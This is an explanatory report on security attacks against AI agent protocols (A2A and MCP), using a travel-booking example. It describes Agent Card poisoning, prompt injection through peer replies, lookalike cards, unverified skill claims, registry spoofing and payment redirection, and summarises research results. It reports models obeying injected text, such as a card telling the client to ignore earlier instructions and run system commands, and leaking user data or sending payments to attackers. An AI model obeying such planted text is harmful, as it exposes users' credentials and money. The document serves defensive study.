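# Attacks on agent infrastructure: deceptive replies, data exfiltration and disruption of joint work

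## How AI agents find one another and share work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling tools or messaging other agents, to complete a task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a chatbot can only write a plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. Agents from different organisations now find one another, delegate work and return results over shared protocols, mainly Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

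Attacks on agent infrastructure exploit the connections that agents use to find one another and share work. An attacker who controls one agent, server, registry or channel can mislead the agents that depend on it, steal their data and credentials, or stall their shared work. Most of these attacks use steps that honest agents also take, so this section first describes how honest agents interact.

### Why organisations connect their agents

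A hotel group and an airline are unlikely to open their databases to each other, but each can provide an agent that answers queries about its free rooms or seats. Companies that wanted their agents to cooperate used to have to write custom code for each new partner. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that engineers in supply chain and financial services kept meeting this problem, and that the cost came from the integrations rather than the agents.

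*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, calculates that a common standard such as MCP lets N models and M tools connect with N + M implementations instead of N × M separate connectors. By the same calculation, twenty client agents and thirty remote ones would need 50 implementations instead of 600 connectors. A common standard also makes suppliers easier to swap, so a company can choose on cost or speed, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) points out.

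More than 150 organisations back A2A, by the foundation's count. Huawei, for example, uses it between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside apps. The public part of the network is still small. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for the files that advertise A2A agents and collected 310. There may be more, because companies can also exchange these files privately.

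### A trip to France

*Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains A2A with the example of a travel planner, which is also used in everything that follows. A user asks one agent for a trip to France that fits the user's calendar, with a suitable hotel, suitable flights and decent weather. That agent delegates all the specialist work. It asks a calendar agent for free dates, checks those dates with a weather agent, has a hotel agent reserve a room and has a flight agent find matching flights. Then it combines the answers into one itinerary.

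A2A calls the travel planner the client agent because it delegates tasks. It is also an orchestrator because it coordinates several other agents. The other four are remote agents, each of which receives a delegated task and returns a result. The hotel agent might in turn delegate the payment to a fifth agent. The sequence of agents through which a task and its partial results pass is the delegation chain. The order of the calls matters because the hotel and flight agents work from dates that the calendar and weather agents supplied. A wrong date at the start therefore produces two wrong bookings, even though the hotel and flight agents carry out their tasks correctly.

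### One exchange in six stages

Lotfi and colleagues divide a complete A2A interaction into discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. The hotel booking passes through them as follows.

Discovery begins with the hotel agent's Agent Card, a JSON file (structured text that programs can parse) in which a remote agent states its name, skills, address and login requirements. The orchestrator normally fetches the card from a fixed path on the hotel company's own domain. It can also get the card from a private registry or from its own configuration, though Rijo (2026) notes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the specification defines no standard interface for registries. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count fourteen fields in the version 1.0 card, eight of them required. Some are machine settings, such as the endpoint, but the agent's description and its list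 of skills, which can include sample requests, are written in prose. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, describes these samples as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a client agent reads them when it decides where to send work. Everything on the card is the provider's own claim, and signing the card is optional.

The orchestrator places the card's prose in its language model's context, which is the text the model reads before it responds. The model then decides whether this agent suits the task, and no person has to look at the card.

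The card specifies the kind of credential the hotel agent expects, which may be an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller) or an OAuth token (a pass that lists the actions its holder may take). The orchestrator obtains the credential outside A2A. According to documentation from the A2A Protocol project, it typically sends the credential in the headers of the web request, separate from the message. This keeps the credential out of the conversation if everything works as designed.

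Authentication in A2A is hop by hop, meaning each agent proves its identity only to the next one in the chain. If the hotel agent calls a payment agent, the payment agent learns from the protocol that the hotel agent is calling, but not which traveller started the chain. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found when they deployed A2A that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking.

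Next the orchestrator sends a message, which is one turn of communication. Each message has a role, which shows whether it came from the client's side or the remote agent, and one or more parts that hold text, files or structured data. The hotel agent can answer a quick question, such as whether the hotel has parking, with a message of its own. For a booking, it will usually open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded state. Ghumare warns developers that unless the client asks otherwise, its call does not return until the task has finished or paused. This default suits a five-second lookup but works badly for a twenty-minute job.

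While the hotel agent works, the orchestrator can check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or register a web address where the hotel agent sends them. The hotel agent returns its results as artifacts, the protocol's term for a task's outputs. An artifact might be a document, an image or, in this case, a structured record of the reservation.

The client agent cannot see how the hotel agent produced that record. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this opaque execution among its guiding principles, under which agents cooperate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The principle makes commercial sense, since rival companies would hardly connect their agents if doing so exposed how those agents worked. But Lotfi and colleagues point out that the client cannot verify what the remote agent did with the task,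 the credentials it received or the artifacts it returned. An orchestrator that receives a confirmation number cannot tell from the protocol whether the hotel agent consulted the reservation system or made the number up.

A task can also pause when the hotel agent needs a further credential or more information, such as whether to book a twin or a double room. A2A has a state for each case. The task resumes once the orchestrator supplies what is missing. The protocol does not limit how many times this can happen.

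The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. The orchestrator can request cancellation at any point before the task ends, but the specification does not guarantee that the request will succeed.

### What each hop carries

A2A specifies the format of these exchanges, and developers decide their content. The table shows one plausible set of contents for the travel example.

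| Hop | Data sent | Data returned | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Destination, preferences, budget | Itinerary | The user's login to the travel service |
| Orchestrator to calendar agent | Length of trip, months to search | Free dates | Token to read the user's calendar |
| Orchestrator to weather agent | Place, candidate dates | Forecast | API key of the travel service, or none |
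| Orchestrator to hotel agent | Dates, guest's name, payment details | Reservation | Token to book rooms |
| Orchestrator to flight agent | Dates, airports, passport details, payment details | Tickets | Token to book flights |
| Hotel agent to its own reservation system | Dates, guest's name | Availability, booking reference | The hotel company's own credential, which the orchestrator never sees |

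The weather agent needs nothing that identifies the traveller, while the flight agent needs a passport number. An orchestrator can limit each message to what the receiving agent needs, but forwarding the whole conversation to every agent is simpler to program and exposes the passport number to the weather agent too. The orchestrator itself holds everything in the table except the hotel company's own credential.

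Tokens limit what an agent may do only if the software receiving them checks them. Fu and colleagues describe a user whose token covers calendar and hotel actions but not flights. If the flight agent relies on an earlier component to compare the token with the request, and doesn't do so itself, the orchestrator can book a flight that the user had no authority to book. Fu and colleagues recommend that every agent verify permissions itself.

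### A2A between peers, MCP between an agent and its tools

In the last row of the table, the hotel agent is using a tool rather than delegating to a peer. MCP covers this case. An MCP server offers an agent tools, which are functions it can run; resources, which are data it can read; and prompts, which are reusable templates. The A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, linking an agent to internal tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, linking agents to each other. Many systems use both at once. Here, the orchestrator reaches the hotel agent over A2A, and the hotel agent reaches the reservation system over MCP, through a connection the orchestrator cannot observe.

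For security, the two protocols differ mainly in who is in charge. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the full control of the host, the application that runs the agent, and A2A remote agents as autonomous peers whose internal workings are hidden. The contrast is real, but "full control" is too strong, because the host decides only when to call a tool and what to send it. If another company runs the MCP server, the host cannot inspect the code behind the tool, just as it cannot look inside a remote agent. MCP servers also advertise themselves much as A2A agents do, with machine-readable descriptions of their tools. Because of these similarities, many attacks on one protocol closely resemble attacks on the other.

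| | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | An agent to another agent | An agent to tools and data |
| Self-description | Agent Card | Descriptions of tools, resources and prompts |
| Typical request | "Reserve a room for these dates" | Run this function with these arguments |
| Origin | Google, April 2025 | Anthropic, November 2024 |
| Passed to the Linux Foundation | June 2025 | December 2025 |

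Since August 2026, A2A and MCP have both belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open software projects. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026. As of November, Rijo lists 1.0.1 as the stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate. MCP names its versions by date. The fifth, 2026-07-28, moved the protocol to a stateless core, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which also puts downloads of MCP's software kits above 400 million a month. The version matters when reading security research because much of the work on A2A tested releases from 2025, when the card had a different address and fields.

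### Why a peer can mislead a model

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A booking program that receives a room price stores it as a number and does not treat anything in the price field as an instruction. A language model instead receives its developer's rules, the user's request and other agents' messages as one run of text, and works out from the wording which parts to act on. Developers can train a model to favour its original rules and can put markers around outside material, but the model still has to interpret the rules and the markers.

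Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in something the model will fetch, such as a web page, an Agent Card or another agent's reply. The hotel agent's description of a room could include a sentence telling the orchestrator to send the traveller's passport number with the next request, and a parser would not distinguish that sentence from the rest of the description.

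A sample orchestrator that Google published with A2A puts details from agents' cards in the same block of text as the developer's instructions. Fu and colleagues reproduce this block, the root instruction, which is the standing text that governs the model. It describes the model as an expert at delegating, gives rules for finding and messaging remote agents, and then lists the available agents with details from their cards. Whoever writes a card therefore writes part of the orchestrator's instructions, unless the developer filters or isolates the card's text.

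Replies from a peer are harder to guard against than a stray web page, partly because the orchestrator asked for them. They arrive on an authenticated connection and concern the task in hand, and because the remote agent's execution is opaque, the orchestrator has little to check them against. An honest remote agent also often has to tell the client what to do, such as send the guest's date of birth, choose between two rooms or log in again, and A2A provides the interruption stage for these requests. An orchestrator that ignored every instruction from a peer could not finish a booking, so it has to judge which requests the task warrants, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A valid login establishes which agent sent the reply, but not whether the reply is true or the request reasonable.

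The resulting harm can violate three classical security goals. Integrity means that data is correct: the hotel exists, the price is accurate, and the itinerary matches what the agents booked. Confidentiality means that data stays with those entitled to it, so only the flight agent receives the passport number. Availability means that the service works when needed, and it is lost if the flight agent keeps asking for more details until the fares are gone. A single injected sentence can damage any of the three by making the orchestrator alter a date (integrity), forward a token (confidentiality) or restart the search (availability).

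## What counts as an attack on agent infrastructure

An attacker can exploit a flaw inside one agent or the connections between agents. Fu and colleagues base their taxonomy of A2A risks on roughly this distinction, separating infrastructure attacks, which target communication channels, registration processes and identity mechanisms, from application attacks, which exploit the logic of a single agent.

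Their examples of infrastructure attacks all involve a remote agent that attacks its clients. It can steal the credentials clients send it, mislead clients with crafted replies, or publish an Agent Card whose links lead to the attacker's machines. Fu and colleagues also include the rug pull, in which an agent or server starts behaving maliciously after others have trusted and integrated it. Their application attacks are floods of requests, prompt injection and uploads of harmful files.

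### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker hacks the hotel agent, which then confirms a room that does not exist. Fu and colleagues count this as an infrastructure attack, even though the infrastructure works as designed. The connection is encrypted, the agent's registration is genuine and its login is valid. The attacker exploits the trust that these mechanisms created, so the case fits the category only if "targeting" the infrastructure includes misusing it.

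Fu and colleagues class a flood of task requests as an application attack, because a hostile client exhausts one agent's resources by opening too many tasks or live-update connections at once. But a flood that stops a hotel agent also stops every travel planner that depends on it. It could therefore count as an infrastructure attack too, since Fu and colleagues list the disruption of collaborative work in that category.

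A prompt injection that arrives through a trusted peer is even harder to classify. The weather agent might read a web page and copy a hidden instruction from it into the forecast, which the orchestrator then obeys. The orchestrator's model treats data as a command, which is a flaw in one agent's logic. But the instruction reached that model through the delegation chain, from an agent whose operator did nothing malicious. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prompt infection" for an injection that arises inside a system, for example through another agent. The term would therefore cover the instruction in the forecast, but not the original injection from the web page.

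Part of the trouble is that Fu and colleagues' categories largely follow the direction of the attack. Their infrastructure attacks go from a remote agent to its clients, and their application attacks mostly go from a client to a remote agent, although floods and injections can go in either direction. Their definition of infrastructure attacks also mentions identity mechanisms, but they discuss impersonation of a legitimate agent under a separate heading, with other Agent Card problems.

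Other researchers classify these attacks differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* sorts threats into seven layers, and Ghumare notes that it places spoofed cards in the layer for agent frameworks. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) sort threats by whether they damage access control, the supply chain or reliable operation, and put the rug pull under the supply chain.

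*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, offers one way to handle such overlaps. It assigns each of 48 threats to the part of the protocol whose guarantees break first, on the grounds that the rest of the damage follows from there. By that rule, the poisoned forecast is an attack on the weather agent. An engineer can use the rule to decide where to start repairs, but it leaves out the harm to the orchestrator.

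A simpler test is whether the attack would still work if the victim had no links to other agents, registries or tool servers. An attack on agent infrastructure needs those links, because the attacker uses discovery, login, delegation or a returned result to harm someone else in the chain. The hacked hotel agent qualifies because an orchestrator working alone could not receive its false reply. The poisoned forecast qualifies once the weather agent passes the instruction on. A traveller who types a malicious prompt to make the orchestrator reveal its own instructions is attacking a single application.

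Flooding the hotel company's server remains a borderline case. Overwhelming it with ordinary web traffic is an old kind of attack that has nothing to do with agents, but opening thousands of A2A tasks, each of which makes a model run, exploits delegation and stalls the other clients waiting for rooms.

### The attacker's position

Lotfi and colleagues consider an attacker who acts as a client, as a remote agent, or as an intermediary that plays both roles in a delegation chain. In every position the attacker has a valid login and sends only messages that A2A allows. In the travel example, the positions look like this:

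| Position | Example | What reaches the attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A sham travel service that books through the hotel agent | The hotel agent's card and replies | Flood the hotel agent; send it injected text or harmful files |
| Remote agent | The weather agent | The task, its data and any credential | Return false results or hidden instructions; keep the data; pause the task again and again |
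| Intermediary | The hotel agent, when it delegates payment to a fifth agent | Requests and results passing in both directions | Alter or withhold them; reuse credentials that pass through |

An attacker could also control a registry to choose which cards a client sees, or tamper with the network between agents. Lotfi and colleagues exclude attacks on the network connection from their analysis. A2A's documentation requires encrypted connections for all production use.

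An agent may be hostile when it joins, or an attacker may take it over later. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) allows for both and gives prompt injection as one means of takeover. Checks at admission can catch a hostile newcomer, but an agent compromised later was honest when it passed them and still holds valid credentials. Fu and colleagues add that such an agent is much less likely to be detected because it is already trusted.

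Anbiaee and colleagues describe a rug pull planned in advance, in which the agent behaves well until others depend on it. Fu and colleagues treat the rug pull as a form of compromise. The client sees the same sudden change in the agent's behavior in both cases.

### Attacks and security goals

Deceptive replies, exfiltration and disruption roughly correspond to attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability. A deceptive reply uses false content or hidden instructions to mislead its receiver. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data or credentials to an attacker. Disruption stalls or slows joint work or raises its cost, even if the final answer is correct.

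The match is imperfect because a deceptive reply is a method, while exfiltration and disruption are outcomes. A reply that gives a false room price damages integrity, but one that contains a hidden instruction can lead to exfiltration or disruption instead.

Many weaknesses also threaten more than one security goal. Lotfi and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities in A2A. Eight threaten confidentiality, five integrity and three availability, with five counted under two goals. Attackers may also have reason to leave one goal alone. Laws and colleagues point out that someone stealing data or running up costs may want the final answer to stay correct so that checking it reveals nothing wrong.

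### The dispute over where the fault lies

Fu and colleagues call A2A "robust and secure by design" and attribute the risks to how companies implement and use it. They compare it with HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web traffic, which also protects users only if the software at both ends handles it properly.

Fu and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product for protecting agents and promotes it at the end of the article. The credits also name a two-person "Google coordination team", and Google created A2A. Neither interest makes the claim wrong, but Fu and colleagues offer no systematic analysis of the specification to support it. They also worked with version 0.2.11 of A2A's software kit, which predates version 1.0 of the protocol.

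The A2A project takes a similar position. Its documentation treats remote agents as standard web-based enterprise applications, so companies can rely on their existing security systems. The project's code samples come with a warning that developers must treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted.

Some researchers wanted changes to A2A within weeks of its launch. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, call it a robust foundation but find critical problems in how it handles payment details, identity documents and other personal information. Anbiaee and colleagues object that A2A sets no strict expiry time for tokens used in sensitive operations, and that its tokens typically grant more access than a task needs. Version 1.0 partly addresses the complaint about access by letting an Agent Card state which permissions each skill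 requires, though this helps only if providers use the option. AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent infrastructure, explains the option in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

### How A2ABreak searches the specification

Lotfi and colleagues' *A2ABreak*, from September 2026, is the most detailed challenge to the claim that A2A is secure by design. It examines the rules of version 1.0, not the software that implements them. It assumes that every party, including the attacker, meets all mandatory and recommended requirements and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed cards. Careless programming therefore cannot explain any attack that remains possible.

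The analysis first converts the specification's prose into statements that a program can search. A language model reads the specification twice, once for structure, such as types of data, and once for rules of behaviour. Merging the results and checking them against the source text leaves 929 statements. Only 283 describe states or changes of state, and most of the rest define data fields.

From those 283, the system builds a finite-state machine, a map of the states an interaction can be in and the permitted transitions between them. A booking might move from "working" to "input required" when the hotel agent asks for a room type. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition can happen. After the system removes duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.

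Lotfi and colleagues then define a vulnerability as a triple (π, ρ, φ):

- π is a feasible attack trace, a sequence of moves on the map that a fully compliant party can carry out.
- ρ is the violated property, which must be a security goal that the specification itself states.
- φ is the missing primitive, the mechanism whose absence permits the violation.

For example, a hotel agent could pause a booking to ask for information and never resume it. The trace runs from "working" to "input required", the violated property is availability, and the missing primitive is a time limit on the pause. These three together count as a vulnerability only if no rule in the specification, even a weakly worded one, prevents the trace.

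Over five runs, the model proposed 17 different candidates. An automated check tried to refute each candidate and rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack.

The two main scores, precision and recall, are calculated from these counts. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were real, so precision is 73.3%. Recall is the share of all real vulnerabilities that the system reports. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. An F1 of 84.6% with this precision implies a recall of 100%.

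Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so Lotfi and colleagues calculated recall only over the candidate flaws that their own system had proposed. The 100% recall means that the automated check discarded nothing the reviewers would have kept, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed.

The map may also have gaps. Lotfi and colleagues tested their extraction method on 14 other protocols that already had validated state machines. When a language model matched labels that differed only in wording, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it misses a similar share of transitions in A2A, it could overlook attacks that depend on them.

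But the map does seem to help. Lotfi and colleagues also gave the specification alone to Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that performs the main analysis in *A2ABreak*, and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, and the same verification process rejected them all, mainly because existing rules blocked them.

Lotfi and colleagues also wrote formal models for three of the 11 findings and used software to search for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. Each search found a violation with A2A's existing protections in place, and adding the proposed mechanism removed the violation.

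None of this involved attacking a running system. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) objects that specification-level work on A2A reveals flaws in the trust model without showing how an attacker would turn them into a complete attack. Lotfi and colleagues list a testbed for reproducing their findings as future work.

### Which gaps a company can close alone

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a protocol is at fault when it leaves a protection to developers. Under Lotfi and colleagues' method, a protocol has a gap if it vaguely delegates a protection to developers. The comparison with HTTPS suggests the opposite rule, under which several of the 11 vulnerabilities would be tasks for developers rather than gaps in the protocol.

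People have described one gap in A2A both as a missing protocol rule and as a software bug. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and Lotfi and colleagues found no rule against one logged-in client using another client's identifier. In *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, the developer amit-raut reported the same missing ownership check as a high-severity bug in A2A's Python software development kit and submitted code to fix it.

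Other faults are more clearly in the implementation. *Reference Grafting in A2A*, by Sakazi, Bruskin and Gelman, describes a server that checks who owns a task when a client requests it directly, but not when the client only refers to it. According to Ghumare, the specification's security section already tells developers to limit every read of a task to callers with access to it.

One company can close some gaps by itself. The hotel company, for example, can record who created each context and refuse everyone else, whatever the protocol requires. But it cannot secure identity along a delegation chain alone. If the orchestrator does not pass on verifiable evidence of who the traveller is, neither the hotel agent nor the payment agent behind it can reconstruct that evidence, so all of them need a common rule. On gaps that one company cannot close, Lotfi and colleagues have the stronger case,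 and "secure by design" is hard to defend.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity problems, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the researchers say they are working with it to address the issues in the specification. This suggests that the maintainers think at least one of the problems is not just for developers to solve.

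### An experiment with thirteen attacks

Laws and colleagues, whose funders include Google, ran an experiment to measure how often attacks succeed against working agents. They used AgentNet, a research system with no orchestrator to oversee the whole job as the travel planner does. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then chooses another agent and sends it the remaining work and the results so far, until one agent decides that the task is complete and answers the user. The process resembles an A2A delegation chain, but AgentNet is a separate system.

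The tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. Laws and colleagues used teams of four. Each team trained on 20 tasks to learn which agents were good at what, then attempted 20 new tasks five times each, for 100 runs per attack. In every run, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. Because that agent had already trained with the team, the set-up is closest to an attacker compromising a previously honest agent.

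Laws and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models: gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a weaker model with downloadable weights. The malicious agent could see the user's original task, the other agents' advertised abilities and any work that reached it. It could send any message, drop a task or delay it, but it could not forge messages from others or read messages between them. It also had no accomplices. The 13 attacks covered all three security goals:

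| Goal | What the malicious agent does |
|---|---|
| Integrity (5 attacks) | Gives the user a wrong answer; tells an honest agent to give one; passes on a false intermediate result; rewrites the user's task; tampers with the record of completed work |
| Availability (4 attacks) | Always delegates to the least capable agent; repeatedly sends a task out and has it sent back; pads the task with long extra text; declares itself coordinator so that all work passes through it |
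| Confidentiality (4 attacks) | Extracts one agent's stored memories; extracts every agent's memories; identifies the model an agent runs on; extracts an agent's standing instructions |

AgentNet's code let agents read their neighbours' memories when deciding where to delegate, which would have made stealing those memories trivial. Laws and colleagues disabled this access, their one change to AgentNet, and found no measurable effect on accuracy.

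Each percentage from this experiment is calculated from fewer than 100 runs. Laws and colleagues measure an attack's effects only in runs where the task reached the malicious agent, which happened in 42% to 74% of runs, depending on the attack and the model. For integrity attacks, they also count only the runs that the team had answered correctly without an attacker, which was 91 of 100 for gpt-6.1-sol and 38 of 100 for Qwen. That leaves about 63 to 67 runs per integrity result for gpt-6.1-sol and about 19 to 25 for Qwen.

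## How a malicious agent gets into the chain

The malicious agent in Laws and colleagues' experiment was part of the team from the start. On an open network, an attacker first has to get into the delegation chain, and one way to begin is with an Agent Card.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe two ways to control a card. A malicious provider can register a domain and publish its own card, which is cheap and requires no break-in. An attacker can also break into a legitimate provider and replace its card. That takes more work, but the attacker inherits any trust the provider had earned, such as a place on a client's approved list. A malicious provider can also lie about its skills, imitate another agent, or behave honestly until clients depend on it.

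### Choosing a hotel agent

Suppose the travel planner knows of three hotel agents. When it starts up, it fetches and stores their cards. A traveller then asks for a room in Paris. The orchestrator's software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the traveller's request, the text of the three cards and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of one agent, and the orchestrator sends that agent a task. All three providers have put text in the model's prompt before any of them receives a task, including the two that will get no work.

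Agent Card poisoning exploits this step by placing instructions or misleading text in a card. *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), by the network-testing company Keysight, demonstrates the attack with a simulated hotel booking in which instructions were hidden in the description on a hotel agent's card. When a user submitted a name, travel dates and payment details, the orchestrator's model planned to send them to an outside address before delegating the booking to the hotel agent as usual.

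Keysight's orchestrator puts every stored card into the prompt, so a poisoned weather card could also interfere with a hotel search. The orchestrator could also send web requests to any address and run Python code. An orchestrator that could only delegate tasks could not have sent those requests, although a poisoned card might still have led it to choose the wrong agent. Keysight reports no success rate, and it sells a product that simulates the attack.

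Any prose field in an agent's card can carry malicious instructions. Fu and colleagues show a card whose sample requests tell the client agent to ignore its earlier instructions and run system commands.

An agent may be able to win a task just by boasting about its abilities. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant gave a model the cards of four dummy agents and asked it to convert one pound into dollars. One agent specialised in currency conversion. Another claimed to do everything well and asked to be chosen every time. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate, but it chose the boastful one. The test was a single question to one model, and it can't separate the effect of the boast from that of the instruction because the winning card contained both.

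Qiao and colleagues tested descriptions without such instructions. They duplicated the card of an air-ticket agent, changed one feature at a time, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 flight-booking requests.

| Difference between the two cards | Preferred card | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name is three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
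| One description repeats the same text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description is positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions have a similar tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

The repeated description contained no new information, yet the card with the normal description received no tasks. The remaining requests went to an orchestrator agent that was also on the list. The comparison of positive and negative descriptions is less realistic, since few providers would criticise their own agent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently. But the preferences matter because an attacker could exploit them with text that looks like ordinary advertising.

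### Skills that nobody has checked

An agent's card can advertise hotel room bookings even if the agent has no connection to any hotel. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A has no way to verify these skills or to make an agent demonstrate them. They call this vulnerability "unattested skill claims".

In this attack, a malicious agent advertises a skill in a sensitive field. A client chooses the agent, logs in and sends it confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result. No step breaks an A2A rule, so the protocol reports no error. A false hotel agent, for example, could collect a guest's name and payment details and return a made-up booking reference.

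Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a statement about each skill, naming the skill, the agent, the agent's signing key and the period for which the statement is valid. A client would check it before delegating a sensitive task. This would make someone other than the provider accountable for the claim, but Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it would not guarantee how the agent behaves when it runs. For example, an attester might test the hotel agent in March, and the provider could install different software in April. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) identifies the same gap in cards generally, noting that nothing inherently ties a card's contents to the software that is running.

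Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested a related attack called capability cloaking, in which an agent's card lists harmless functions but its software does something else. They built a system of one orchestrator and three remote agents from the A2A project's official samples and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. The orchestrator and remote agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues then made one agent malicious and gave the system 100 ordinary tasks in each field.

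They counted the attack as successful if the system remained unaware of the malicious agent, which happened every time. The system's score on the ordinary tasks also fell:

| Field | Score without the malicious agent | Score with it | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

The malicious agent had instructions to invent all its data, multiply every number by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and add a banner announcing that the data was fabricated. Because the attack was so crude, its 100% success rate reflects the sample system's lack of checks more than the attacker's skill. Official samples teach developers how to use a protocol, and a company would probably add its own checks to a production system, but a developer who copied the sample unchanged would have no protection against even this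 attack.

### Copies and false addresses

An attacker can imitate an agent that clients already trust instead of inventing a new one. Fu and colleagues call this "card shadowing" when the attacker copies a legitimate agent's skills, and "impersonation" when the attacker imitates its identity or behaviour. The false card might have a slightly misspelt name and nearly identical skill descriptions, but an address that leads to the attacker's server. An orchestrator that searches a registry for "hotel booking" may find both the real card and the copy, while one that fetches the card from the hotel company's known domain will not find the copy.

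Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell such copies from the original. They generated a genuine card and ten lookalikes, each with one small change, such as a letter from another alphabet in the name, a different address or a new version number. A model then had to pick one card, and the attack succeeded if it picked a lookalike. The average success rate across five models was 82.0% in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance.

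These rates sound alarming, but a random choice among one genuine card and ten lookalikes would be wrong 91% of the time. The models did slightly better than that. Li and colleagues also varied the number of lookalikes and concluded that even a modest increase makes discovery fail almost every time. Most of the increase comes from the arithmetic of having more wrong options:

| Lookalikes beside one genuine card | Attack success | Expected from random choice |
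|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The results are better evidence that models cannot recognise the genuine card than that they prefer fakes. Some cases may have been impossible to get right, because a version change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 does not show which card came first. The simpler of the benchmark's two prompts also asked only for an agent able to do the task, and every lookalike was described as one. An attacker who fills a registry with copies could still benefit, since each copy would be chosen some of the time in place of the original. The client can avoid the problem by checking the provider's domain or signature with ordinary software instead of asking a model to guess.

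An attacker who controls the registry can make it return a false address, and so does not need a convincing copy of an agent. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, tested this with uAgents, a Fetch.ai framework whose agents look up one another's addresses in a central registry. Louck pointed the real software at a false registry, which returned the attacker's address. The software delivered a payment message there without checking whether the address belonged to the agent it had looked up. No language model took part in this step, so a better model would not have prevented the misdelivery.

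### Payment agents and unverified services

Louck's study also covers CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays for their services through the Solana blockchain. In one example, an agent booking a business trip asks a marketplace for a payment service. The description it receives includes a supposed compliance rule requiring all payments to go to an address that belongs to the attacker. The agent follows the rule, and the payment appears normal in the records.

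The first of this attack's two parts is getting the false description to the agent. CoralOS accepts whatever its marketplace returns without checking a signature, and Louck reports that delivery from a rogue marketplace succeeded every time, whichever model the agent used. That figure applies only to an attacker who already controls the marketplace or has hijacked its internet address, so it does not measure how easily an ordinary seller could list a fraudulent service.

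The model then has to follow the instruction in the description. Louck tested eight models with three versions of the false instruction and three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. Twenty trials of each combination gave 180 per model and 1,440 in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's address for the payment, so a refusal that quoted the address did not count.

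| Model | Trials in which it chose the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Louck attributes the differences to alignment training, which teaches models how to behave, rather than to size, and notes that the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted every attempt. But the eight models come from five companies and differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a company that switches to a cheaper model may also remove its only protection against a false description.

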